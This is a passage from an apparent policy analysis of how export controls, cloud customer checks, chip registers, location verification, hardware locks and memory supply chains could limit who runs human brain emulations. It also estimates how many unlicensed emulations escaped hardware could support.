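People can be kept from using advanced chips, but governments hold few of them, so they have to restrict access through the companies that sell or rent out the chips, or through the chips themselves. The five main ways to do this are export controls, identity checks on customers who rent computing power, registers of chips, checks on where chips are, and locks built into the hardware.

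In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an April 2026 review of the engineering literature, Ansari rated how close twenty hardware mechanisms are to being usable. Eight have at least one version that is "currently deployable", meaning that a working prototype or product exists. Five are "near-term", which means they need engineering but no fundamental research. Six require research and development and have no working prototype, and one is "speculative", meaning it is only a concept. Ansari did not test any of the mechanisms, and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed.

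The table combines his ratings with US law, which controls chips based on American technology even when they are abroad.

| Means of exclusion | Ansari's rating | American law in early December 2026 | Does it reach chips already sold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Currently deployable | In force, and wider since November | Partly, when a chip changes hands or use |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Near-term | A duty only under some export rules | Yes, if a cloud company owns the chips |
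| Chip register | Near-term | Optional in a pending bill, for exported chips | Only if owners or sellers report them |
| Location checks | Near-term in software; tamper-resistant versions require R&D | One option in the same bill | Possibly, through new software on some chips |
| Locks built into chips | Requires R&D | No requirement | Mostly not |

### Export controls

The United States has restricted sales of its most powerful chips to China since 2022, but it has loosened the rules for some of them. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers if 25 per cent of the proceeds went to the United States, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). In January the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*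 (2026), under which officials review applications for such chips case by case. The conditions in the Federal Register cap shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the amount shipped to customers in the United States. The buyer must also check its customers' identities to prevent unauthorised remote use of the chips.

The US Commerce Department tightened its rules on remote use amid concern that China was renting Nvidia's chips through data centres in Southeast Asia, as described in CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026). Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, anyone who sends advanced chips to a data centre abroad needs a licence if they know that it will supply significant computing power to companies based in China or another country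 under an American arms embargo. Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, unless the buyer is an American company or its subsidiary and the seller files reports.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Total processing performance is a chip's arithmetic rate multiplied by the length of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Data centres networked to work as a single system count together, and the rule applies even if the owner changes what the chips are used for after export.

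The rule would cover emulations more easily than the AI laws based on training compute, because it depends on how much hardware a customer can use, and nobody would have to decide whether an emulated brain is an AI model. The only use it exempts is commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops. One emulation of the central size would need 20,000 H100s, which is 26 times the threshold. The 1,250-chip version would be at 1.6 times the threshold, and the 15-chip version at 2 per cent of it. But the threshold is based on arithmetic speed, so an owner could bring the 1,250-chip version under it by using chips with an H100's memory and half its speed.

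These controls also depend on the buyer's nationality. An American company could buy 20,000 chips to run an emulation in the United States without an export licence, and its Brazilian subsidiary could do the same in Brazil if the seller filed the reports. For emulations, the November rule is therefore most useful as a legal model. Congress or the Commerce Department could require a licence for any sale where the seller knows that the buyer will run unlicensed emulations, whatever the buyer's country. The November rule also deleted an export category for AI model weights, which was probably the closest thing in these controls to a category for an emulation file. The previous administration had created that category, but nobody had ever enforced it.

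### How much gets through

On 3 December Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with the company's chips into China, though he said Nvidia had complied with the rules (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In March the Justice Department charged three people with illegally diverting $2.5 billion worth of American servers and AI technology to China, according to a Chinese-language report by Sputnik (2026), the Russian state news agency.

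At about $31,000 per H100, the price implied by Scher and colleagues' figures for 2025, $2.5 billion would buy 80,000 chips, enough for four emulations of the central size. The actual number of chips would be lower because servers contain other expensive parts. The charges are still allegations.

Even 80,000 chips would be only 0.4 per cent of the 20.2 million leading AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten count worldwide. Ansari cites an assessment that the controls have mostly succeeded and that diversion is relatively small. That may well be right if the controls are meant to slow a rival country's AI industry, which needs millions of chips. But a single emulation needs only 0.1 per cent of the world's stock, so stopping every unauthorised emulation would require keeping even that many chips from one determined buyer. The record since 2022 gives little reason to expect this. A leak of that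 size would matter much less if the aim were to limit the total number of emulations or keep one owner from dominating.

### Checking who rents

Someone who cannot buy 20,000 chips might rent them. A 2023 executive order required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers, but the government revoked it in January 2025. Export rules now impose similar duties. Under the November rule, data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must investigate whether companies in embargoed countries own or control their customers. Senator Tim Scott, who chaired the December hearing, cited reports that Chinese developers were using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). These checks reveal who owns a customer, but a regulator of emulations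 would also need to know what the customer is running.

Ansari considers identity checks straightforward for one provider but difficult across several. A customer refused by one company can try another, or split a job between companies so that each part looks small. He cites a calculation that the developers of BLOOM, a language model, could have disguised its training run of 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP as 58 separate jobs.

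An emulation's owner couldn't use this trick. The chips have to exchange spikes at least a thousand times per second of brain activity, so one provider would have to host the whole emulation. Under one proposal that Ansari describes, providers would add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings as the total approached a legal threshold. They would notice an emulation of the central size on its first day, because it would use 480,000 chip-hours a day, but a customer running a 15-chip emulation, at $30 an hour, would look like thousands of other small customers.

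A population of emulations is easier to spread across providers than a single emulation. Someone with ten could run each one with a different company, and no company would know that the customer had more than one. Providers would have to pool their records before a regulator could enforce a limit on how many emulations one person controls.

Cloud companies already suspend customers routinely, and Ansari rates suspension as currently deployable. It would be more effective against emulations than against AI developers, who can still use a trained model after losing the large cluster that produced it. An emulation's owner would keep the file too, but could not run it again without finding another 20,000 chips. If the owner had no recent backup, a suspension could also erase some of the emulated person's recent memories. Copying the 1.6 petabytes of a running emulation over a 100-gigabit link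 takes about a day and a half, so the owner would need at least that much notice to save them.

None of this reaches an owner who runs the emulation on private machines, or a provider in a country that doesn't cooperate.

### Knowing who has the chips, and where

The main American proposal for tracking chips after sale is the Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026, and negotiators have been considering whether to include it in the annual defence bill. As of 7 December, the Senate had not passed the chip export bills attached to the defence bill, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026).

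*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's text, under which the Commerce Department would have to act within a year of the bill becoming law to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips in foreign countries. The department could choose among several mechanisms, including on-site audits and location checks. It could also record the location and user of every exported advanced chip, but would not have to. Requirements for stronger mechanisms might come as late as four years after enactment. Rehman has no legal training and relies on the wording of the bill.

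In a location check, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server times the reply. A reply within one millisecond proves that the chip is less than about 100 kilometres away, because light in optical fibre could not make a longer round trip in that time. The H100 already has a secure area that could do the signing. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost under $1 million over several years.

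People with a commercial interest disagree about whether tracking chips is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately, but never in writing, that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Sputnik noted that three companies that wrote to Congress in support of the bill develop location technology.

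For emulations, a register of chips' locations and owners would be more useful than location checks alone, which don't show who is using a chip or for what. The register would show who had enough chips in one region to run an emulation, and location checks could confirm the listed locations. An owner whose 20,000 chips were scattered across ten countries could not use them to run one emulation at a useful speed. The pending bill would leave a large gap because it covers only chips in foreign countries.

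Rehman objects that the bill's audits need only be "periodic", so owners could remove evidence before the inspectors arrived. Hiding 20,000 H100s would mean moving 2,500 eight-chip servers, which is a lot of work and hard to conceal. Saving an emulation and loading other software would be easier and could take minutes. Scheduled visits are enough for counting chips, but inspectors would have to arrive unannounced to see what is running.

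### Locks built into chips

A lock would let a government withdraw permission after a sale. In the most detailed design that Ansari reviews, engineers spread thousands of small security circuits across a chip, and each controls some logic that the chip needs. A licence with an official digital signature gives the chip an allowance of computation. When the allowance runs out, the circuits block that logic and the chip stops working. Ten thousand of these circuits would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100.

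Expiring licences suit emulations better than AI training. A developer needs permission only until the training run ends, while an emulation's operator would have to renew the licence for as long as the emulation ran. A government could therefore correct an early mistake, such as licensing an operator who later turned out to be abusive, by refusing to renew the licence.

In another scheme, a chip without a valid licence falls to 1 per cent of its normal performance. That would ruin an AI training run, but if the limit affected only arithmetic, the chips could still hold an emulation in memory. At 1 per cent, 20,000 H100s do the arithmetic of 200, and an emulation needs about 10,000 to run in real time. The emulation would run at roughly a fiftieth of normal speed, so an hour of questioning a stolen copy would take about two days. A lock meant to stop every unauthorised emulation has to disable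 the memory as well.

Limits on communication between chips could also work better for emulations than for AI. American officials have asked for comments on a limit of one gigabyte per second between a chip and any chip outside an approved group. Ansari rates this as speculative and cites doubts that it will work for long on AI, because developers are learning to train models with much less communication. Emulations have no comparable way around the limit, because spikes that arrive late change what the brain does next.

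A limit of one gigabyte per second probably would not stop an owner who kept closely connected neurons in the same group of chips. If the emulation ran on 20,000 chips and neurons spiked once per second on average, sending one chip's spikes to another chip would take about 20 megabytes per second. If the limit applied to all of a chip's traffic outside its group, each chip could send every spike to 50 outside chips. A limit ten times lower would allow only five, which might prevent the emulation from running in real time, but it would also disrupt much legitimate computing.

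An owner who has the chip in hand can try to break its lock. Ansari thinks that opening and editing thousands of chips one by one would be uneconomic even for a state. That expense would help the regulator if an emulation needed 20,000 chips, but it would be little obstacle if an emulation needed only 15. It also would not help if someone found a software flaw that unlocked every chip of the same model, or tampered with the design before the factory made the chips.

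Chip makers would need 18 months to four years to develop such locks, according to an estimate Ansari cites, and the locked chips would take another four years to become widespread. If work began now, they would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Political opposition could add to the delay, since countries that import chips are unlikely to welcome locks under foreign control. Nobody is close to running a human emulation, however, so governments may have longer to prepare for emulations than they had for AI. They would have to ask every buyer of AI chips to accept the locks years before there was an emulation to control, so the locks will probably come only if governments want them for AI.

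### Chips already sold

All these measures work best on new chips, because a seller can attach conditions to a sale. Imposing conditions on the millions of AI chips that companies already own is much harder, and American regulators have recently been cautious about trying. In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security clarified that exporters still needed licences for Chinese-owned companies abroad. But data centres that had received chips without the right licence could keep using and servicing them until further notice, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* (2026).

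The November rule goes further, but it still relies on restricting future sales. Data centres that were already supplying significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one face "future export restrictions". This is a serious threat to a cloud company, which has to keep buying newer chips to compete, but it matters much less to someone who already has all the hardware they want.

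An emulation's owner could go years without buying new chips. The human brain doesn't grow, so the chips that run one emulation this year could run it for as long as they last. At the 2025 price, 20,000 H100s cost about $625 million. If 5 per cent of them failed each year, the owner would need 1,000 replacements a year, so 5,000 spares bought at the start would last five years. Cutting off supplies would have no effect during that time, unless the owner also depended on the manufacturer for repairs or software.

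Without spare chips, an emulation's owner would run into problems sooner than an AI company. A company that serves a language model from 20,000 chips and loses 200 can still handle 99 per cent as many requests. An emulation that only just fits into the memory of 20,000 chips can't run on 19,800 unless its owner prunes more synapses or moves part of it into ordinary memory, which slows it down. A regulator who wants a cut-off to take effect quickly should therefore also restrict the sale of spare parts, including second-hand chips.

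Besides older AI chips, people could use gaming graphics cards, which millions already own. High-end models such as Nvidia's RTX 4090 have 24 gigabytes of fast memory. Matching the memory of the central estimate would take about 67,000 of these cards, and matching the 1,250-chip version would take about 4,200. Gaming cards lack the fast direct links of data-centre chips, so they would probably run an emulation slowly. They would also need a building, power and a network, which would expose the larger version to detection. But an emulation that needs 15 H100s would fit in the memory of 50 gaming cards, which a buyer could collect from ordinary shops.

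## Do a few suppliers still control what an emulation needs?

Export controls, cloud checks and chip locks all rely on a few companies that governments can reach. Sastry and colleagues described this concentration among makers of AI accelerators. An emulation needs memory more than arithmetic, so a regulator has to know whether the memory also comes from only a few companies, and whether other machines could replace accelerators.

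### The chain behind an accelerator

Several kinds of company help make a leading accelerator. A firm such as Nvidia designs the chip. A factory prints the design onto silicon, and the finest circuits require machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. A memory maker stacks thin layers of DRAM into high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A packaging plant then mounts the HBM beside the processor and joins the two with thousands of tiny wires, which carry far more data than the links to memory elsewhere on a circuit board.

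Several steps in making advanced chips each have one dominant supplier. Sastry and colleagues report that in 2020 TSMC had about 90 per cent of the contract market for chips with circuits of 10 nanometres or finer, and Samsung had the rest. ASML's EUV machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so nobody could replace the company quickly.

Nvidia's lead has lasted. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will ship 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, equal to 23 million H100s, and use about half of the world's HBM. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million, equal to 880,000 H100s, or less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's total.

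Someone who bought 20,000 H100s for one emulation would spend most of the money on processors and need only about half of their arithmetic. At $15 per gigabyte, which Epoch AI treats as a low price for HBM, the 80 gigabytes in an H100 are worth about $1,200, or 4 per cent of the chip's 2025 price. The buyer would therefore have a strong reason to look for hardware with more memory and less arithmetic.

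### Who makes the memory

The DRAM market, which includes HBM, is also concentrated. Samsung and SK hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States together took 87 per cent of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to figures from the market-research firm TrendForce reported in 박 (2026), *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*.

| Link in the chain | Leading suppliers | Share | Does an emulation need it? |
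|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | All of them (2024) | Only if it runs on the densest chips |
| Contract manufacturing at 10 nanometres or finer | TSMC and Samsung | About 90% and 10% (2020) | It helps, but denser circuits mainly add arithmetic |
| Data-centre graphics processors | Nvidia | Over 90% (2024) | Not if another chip has enough memory |
| DRAM, including HBM | Samsung, SK hynix and Micron | 37.8%, 28.7% and 20.6% of revenue (third quarter of 2026) | Yes |

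The main challenger is CXMT, a Chinese company. Its share of DRAM revenue rose from 5 to 9 per cent in a year, according to figures from another research firm, Counterpoint, cited in 박 (2026), *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장*. Over the same period its quarterly revenue grew sevenfold and its gross margin reached 89.5 per cent, which gives it plenty of money to expand. CXMT grew while American controls kept the most advanced lithography machines out of China, so ordinary DRAM does not seem to depend on ASML's EUV monopoly.

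Concentration would help a regulator only if the suppliers could notice an emulation's order among all the others. Counterpoint's average price for the quarter was $1.90 per gigabit, according to 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026), and total revenue was nearly $200 billion. From these figures:

$1.90 × 8 gigabits ≈ $15.20 per gigabyte

1.6 million gigabytes × $15.20 ≈ $24 million

$200 billion ÷ $15.20 per gigabyte ≈ 13 billion gigabytes, or 13,000 petabytes

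The memory for one emulation of the central size would cost about $24 million and equal roughly 1/8,000 of one quarter's DRAM production. A buyer could split the order among dozens of dealers. DRAM makers could hardly detect the purchase, even if they all wanted to help.

### Why China's memory shortage would not prevent an emulation

The HBM market is much smaller, and a shortage of HBM currently limits China's AI chips. Before American controls on HBM took effect in December 2024, Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks. Epoch AI expects them to use these up in 2026. After that, Huawei will depend on smuggling and two Chinese makers, CXMT and the smaller XMC. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei could produce only about 1 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia through 2028.

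That is a severe limit for a company competing in AI, but one emulation needs far less. Epoch AI's median estimate is that Chinese-made HBM will be enough for about 240,000 of Huawei's new Ascend 950DT chips in 2026, each with 96 gigabytes:

240,000 × 96 gigabytes ≈ 23 petabytes

1.6 petabytes ÷ 23 petabytes ≈ 7 per cent

One emulation would take about 17,000 of these chips. Each has roughly half the arithmetic speed of an H100 and similar memory bandwidth, so together they would match the arithmetic speed of about 8,300 H100s. An emulation needs about 10,000 H100s to run in real time. On these figures, a Chinese state project could run one at nearly normal speed on chips with Chinese memory, using a small part of one year's supply.

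Huawei also makes a version without HBM, the Ascend 950PR. Epoch AI thinks it uses something closer to LPDDR, the low-power DRAM found in phones, which CXMT already makes in large quantities. Each chip holds 128 gigabytes, so about 12,500 of them could store an emulation. Each can read 1.6 terabytes per second. If scattered reads reach 10 to 30 per cent of that speed, as djbinder expects for H100s, the 12,500 chips would deliver 2 to 6 petabytes per second. A pruned emulation needs about 5.5 petabytes per second to run in real time. Allowing for the chips' weaker arithmetic too, it would run at between a third and two-thirds of real time. Huawei planned to ship 750,000 of these chips in 2026.

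Software might slow these versions down further. Huawei's programming tools are much less mature than Nvidia's, and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek could not complete a training run on Huawei's Ascend chips even with help from Huawei's engineers. But whoever built an emulation would have to write most of its software on any hardware.

China's disadvantage is also smaller, and shrinking faster, in memory than in arithmetic. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia's output has nearly 200 times the computing power of what Huawei could build with Chinese HBM, but only 73 times as much usable HBM. It expects these ratios to fall to about 100 for computing power and 11 for HBM by 2028. Nvidia keeps increasing the arithmetic its chips can do per gigabyte of memory, which helps with language models but would do little for an emulation. Statistics in H100-equivalents usually count only arithmetic,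 so they make China look further from being able to run emulations than it is.

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is probably one of China's largest AI sites. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), by Cottier and Bye of Epoch AI, uses satellite images and Huawei's chip sales to estimate that about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910B chips were working there. Together these equal about 81,000 H100s, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is only about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects growth to 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

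The site's 105,000 910C chips could store eight emulations and run them in real time. Each chip has 128 gigabytes of memory, for a total of about 13.4 petabytes, and together the chips match the arithmetic of 81,000 H100s. That many H100s would be enough for four emulations, at 20,000 per emulation.

Horinger says less about what China can make without foreign suppliers. A teardown of Huawei's 910C found processor dies from TSMC and high-bandwidth memory from Samsung and SK hynix. Even with foreign parts, Huawei can't make enough chips to meet demand inside China. In September it shelved its plans to sell AI chips abroad, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026). For now, someone outside China who wanted to avoid American chips would have trouble buying Huawei's.

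### A supercomputer without graphics processors

LineShine, the machine in Shenzhen that ran CerebroSim, has no graphics processors. Each of its 22,680 nodes contains two LX2 processors with 304 Arm cores apiece, according to Dongarra's *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (2026). Arm is a processor design common in phones. The LX2's cores have built-in units for matrix multiplication, which is normally the job of an accelerator.

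Each node has 64 gigabytes of HBM and 512 gigabytes of ordinary DRAM, so the whole machine has about 1.5 petabytes of HBM and 11.5 petabytes of DRAM. One emulation of the central size, spread over all the nodes, could keep about nine-tenths of its data in HBM. That would help with speed, since in tests *CerebroSim* delivered spikes fastest when both the synapses and the index to them were in HBM.

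LineShine, one such machine, has stored a network with as many neurons as a human brain and 100 trillion randomly wired synapses, but this doesn't show that it could run an emulation in real time. At the rate CerebroSim sustained, about 1 per cent of the machine's peak, the event-driven version of the detailed scenario would run 12 to 57 times slower than real time. It would probably run faster than that, because Hodgkin-Huxley neurons involve a lot of regular arithmetic, which suits the LX2's cores. Low rates are normal for calculations that use data scattered across memory. On a standard benchmark of such calculations, LineShine reached 1 per cent of its peak and the American supercomputer El Capitan reached 0.6 per cent.

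Nobody has disclosed who makes the LX2. Dongarra reports that the manufacturer and fabrication process "are not stated", and he does not name the HBM supplier. ITPro's *A Chinese supercomputer just secured first place on the TOP500 list* reports that Jon Peddie Research has called the chip Huawei's, and Tom's Hardware's *China bypasses US GPU bans with 1.54 exaflops LineShine supercomputer* also attributes the design to Huawei.

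The LX2's most likely manufacturer is SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, but this is an inference. Epoch AI expects American controls on lithography machines to keep SMIC from making chips denser than the 5-nanometre class until at least the end of the decade. SMIC works around the controls by exposing each layer several times with older machines, which is slower and more expensive. The LX2 might also contain foreign parts, as the Ascend 910C does.

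Sastry and colleagues argue that a chip register could work because it would be very hard to build a secret factory for chips near the state of the art. But the public still does not know which company made LineShine's 45,000 processors, and a foreign register would have missed them unless China had chosen to report them.

A threshold based on arithmetic would also underrate the LX2. The chip does about a quarter as much 16-bit arithmetic as an H100 but has 3.6 times as much memory (288 gigabytes). The rule would therefore have to cover processors as well as accelerators and count their HBM and DRAM. Even a good rule would not help if China refused inspections.

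### Chips that compute with spikes

Neuromorphic chips have many small cores, each of which stores its own neurons and synapses and sends a message only when a neuron fires. This avoids most of the traffic between processor and memory that slows down other machines.

In *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025) at Sandia National Laboratories put the wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain on 12 of Intel's Loihi 2 chips. The brain has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. The team merged synapses that joined the same pair of neurons, which left 15 million connections. They then activated about 20 sugar-sensing neurons and compared the resulting activity with the same experiment in ordinary software. The chips produced statistically similar results and ran orders of magnitude faster, especially when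 fewer neurons were firing.

The model was very simple. Each neuron had two variables, the connections never changed strength, and every signal took 1.8 milliseconds to arrive. The wiring was still hard to fit on the chip, because each core has only a little memory of its own and a few of the fly's neurons have around 10,000 connections, far more than most.

Storage would be the main obstacle to emulating a human brain on this hardware. At the fly model's density, a chip holds about 1.25 million connections, so 100 trillion synapses would take 80 million chips. An H100 could hold about 4,000 times as many synapses as one of these chips did.

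Better packing could reduce the number. Intel's largest Loihi 2 system, Hala Point, has a stated capacity of 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. About 75 of these systems would have as many neurons as a human brain, but holding 100 trillion synapses would take nearly 800, and holding 170 trillion would take more than 1,300. Reproducing real wiring would probably take even more, since the fly's brain was so hard to fit. An emulation that learned would also have to store several changing values for each synapse.

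Intel designs and manufactures Loihi 2 itself, so making more would require Intel, which American regulators can reach easily, but not Nvidia, TSMC or the companies that make HBM. Other designs might be easier to copy. SpiNNaker, a European project, uses Arm cores with a network built for spikes, and Wang and colleagues list SpiNNaker 2 among the newer systems that have eased earlier limits on memory and connections. A country that can design a processor like the LX2 could probably design something similar. It would still need memory for all the synapses, and DRAM is the cheapest place to store them.

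### Gaming cards and ordinary servers

A single graphics processor can already simulate a nervous system the size of an insect's, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. At 16 bytes each, the 50 million synapses in a fly's brain would fill less than a gigabyte, so even a cheap gaming card could hold them. A card with 24 gigabytes could hold about 1.5 billion synapses, less than 0.001% of the 170 trillion in a human brain. The largest runs so far have used supercomputers or data-centre processors.

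Gaming cards come from some of the same suppliers as accelerators, so governments could restrict new sales of gaming cards too. This would not affect the millions already in use.

Ordinary servers are the easiest substitute to make outside the controlled supply chain, because they do not need HBM or advanced packaging. China makes its own DRAM and now, apparently, its own server processors. But a group of servers just large enough to store an emulation would run it at a few per cent of real time. That might be acceptable to someone who wanted to question a stolen copy, and the memory would cost about as much as 800 H100s.

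### Would memory be a better point of control?

There is a good case for regulating HBM because only a few companies make it, and they sell mainly to chip designers rather than the public. An emulation that has to run at least as fast as a person will probably need either HBM or many chips with slower memory. If HBM makers reported every sale, regulators could estimate how much each chip company had received and compare the total with the finished chips on a register. Rules on HBM would therefore help most with limiting how many emulations run and how fast, or with keeping one owner from dominating.

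Control over the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would not reliably stop a single emulation. By December 2024, Chinese companies had stockpiled enough foreign HBM for one to two million Ascend chips. At 128 gigabytes per chip, one emulation would need about 1 per cent of that stockpile.

Restricting ordinary DRAM would be much worse, because everyone else needs it too and it is already scarce. Revenue in the third quarter was 369 per cent higher than a year earlier, while the amount of memory shipped rose by only about 4 per cent, according to 凤凰网, so most of the growth came from higher prices. Suppliers' stocks were at historic lows in the second quarter, according to Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026). Counterpoint does not expect most of the big new factories to open until 2028.

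Part of the demand for DRAM comes from AI agents, which need more CPUs alongside the GPUs. Cloud companies used to install four GPUs for each CPU in their AI systems and now install two. In Nvidia's newest racks, each CPU comes with 1.5 terabytes of DRAM, almost three times as much as before. About 1,070 of these CPUs would have the 1.6 petabytes that one emulation needs. A rule that required a licence for that much DRAM would apply to almost every large AI data centre, and an order for one emulation's memory would look the same as any other.

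If governments restricted memory supply further, hospitals, schools and small firms would probably wait longest, because they have less bargaining power than the large companies already affected by the shortage. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory and flash storage will take 47 per cent of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68 per cent in 2027. 박 reports that makers of computers and phones are already struggling to absorb higher prices. Even Nvidia is reducing the memory planned for next year's flagship chip. A rich buyer who wanted one emulation could still pay more, since doubling the price of DRAM would add only $24 million to the cost.

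Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale AI computing and non-AI computing from compute governance, to protect privacy and limit economic damage. A general restriction on DRAM would go against that recommendation, because every computer on sale uses DRAM. More narrowly, regulators could keep controlling sales of advanced chips, but consider each chip's memory as well as its arithmetic speed, and include processors with built-in HBM, such as the LX2. They could then leave DRAM sales unrestricted and ask only the owners of very large linked systems to register them.

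HBM will also become harder to control as more companies make it. Epoch AI cites an estimate that CXMT will devote 100,000 wafers a month to HBM by 2028, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. Analysts also expect the company to triple its total DRAM capacity by 2030. Its customers will include Chinese chip designers other than Huawei, such as Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba. If nobody can run a human emulation until the 2030s, a regulator will probably face more suppliers of fast memory than today, and some of them will be beyond the reach of American law.

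## How many emulations could run outside control, now and later?

No system of controls will cover every chip. Smugglers divert some, some governments refuse inspections, and some owners will not register what they have. A short formula gives the number of emulations, *N*, that could run on the hardware that escapes:

*N* = *S* × *e* ÷ *k*

Here *S* is the world's stock of AI chips, *e* is the share of it outside control, and *k* is the hardware that one emulation needs. *S* and *k* are in H100-equivalents.

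### The number today

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running by then. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that growth held through 2026, about 42 million H100-equivalents would be running by the end of the year.

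*US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang 2026) implies a similar total. It reports that more than 60 very large sites have the equivalent of 12 million H100s, or about 27 per cent of the world's capacity. That makes 44 million worldwide, though some of those sites were still under construction. Forty million H100-equivalents is a reasonable round number for December 2026.

If 1 per cent of that stock escapes control, 400,000 H100-equivalents are available for unlicensed use. They could run 20 emulations if each needs 20,000 chips, 320 if each needs 1,250, or about 27,000 if each needs 15.

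The 1 per cent is an assumption. Five cloud companies owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so most of the stock is easy to find. But a regulator backed only by American and allied law would miss more than smuggled chips, because about 10 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

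| Share outside control | Basis for the share | Emulations at 20,000 H100s each | At 1,250 each | At 15 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 80,000 H100s, the most that $2.5 billion of allegedly smuggled goods could contain | 4 | 64 | 5,300 |
| 1% | Round assumption | 20 | 320 | 27,000 |
| 5% | A million chips in 20 million that investigators might fail to trace | 100 | 1,600 | 133,000 |
| 10% | China's share, if China stays outside the system | 200 | 3,200 | 267,000 |

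These numbers are upper limits because they assume that all the escaped chips are used for emulations and that the chips are in large enough clusters. If the 400,000 chips were split into forty clusters of 10,000, they could still run all 320 of the smaller emulations, but no cluster could hold an emulation of the central size.

Counting in H100-equivalents probably makes the first column too high. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts each chip to H100-equivalents by its peak speed on 8-bit numbers, but memory determines how many emulations fit. Nvidia's 2026 chips average about 3.9 H100-equivalents each, so each would need about 312 gigabytes of fast memory to match the memory of 3.9 H100s. They probably have less, because Nvidia has been increasing arithmetic speed faster than memory. For Chinese chips, H100-equivalents give too low a count. Huawei's Horinger site, for example, could hold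 about twice as many emulations as one would estimate from its H100-equivalents.

A few unlicensed emulations would matter most in the early years, when few run legally. If regulators had licensed ten emulations, twenty unlicensed ones would make up two-thirds of the total. If one owner had all twenty, that owner would hold most of the world's emulations, which the controls were meant to prevent. Twenty would be a small share if thousands were licensed, but even if every AI chip on Earth ran emulations, there would be room for only about 2,000 of the central size, and AI companies want those chips for their own models.

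### When could a small owner run one?

As chips improve, the 20,000 figure stays the same because an H100-equivalent is a fixed amount of hardware. What changes is the number of current chips needed to supply that amount, and their cost. Many small firms could afford to run an emulation if the hardware cost about $500,000, the price of 16 H100s in 2025. Reaching that price from the 2025 price of 20,000 H100s would take about 10.3 halvings.

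The speed of those halvings depends on what one measures. Going by Zanichelli and colleagues' comparison, the leading supercomputer's arithmetic grew 42,400-fold between 2004 and 2024 while its memory grew 540-fold. That gives two very different doubling times:

20 years ÷ log₂ 42,400 ≈ 1.3 years (arithmetic)

20 years ÷ log₂ 540 ≈ 2.2 years (memory)

| Trend | Time to double | Time for 10.3 doublings |
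|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic of the leading supercomputer, 2004 to 2024 | 1.3 years | 13 years |
| Memory of the leading supercomputer, 2004 to 2024 | 2.2 years | 23 years |
| Arithmetic per dollar of AI chips, up about 30 per cent a year | 2.6 years | 27 years |
| Memory bandwidth, up 1.6-fold every two years | 2.9 years | 30 years |

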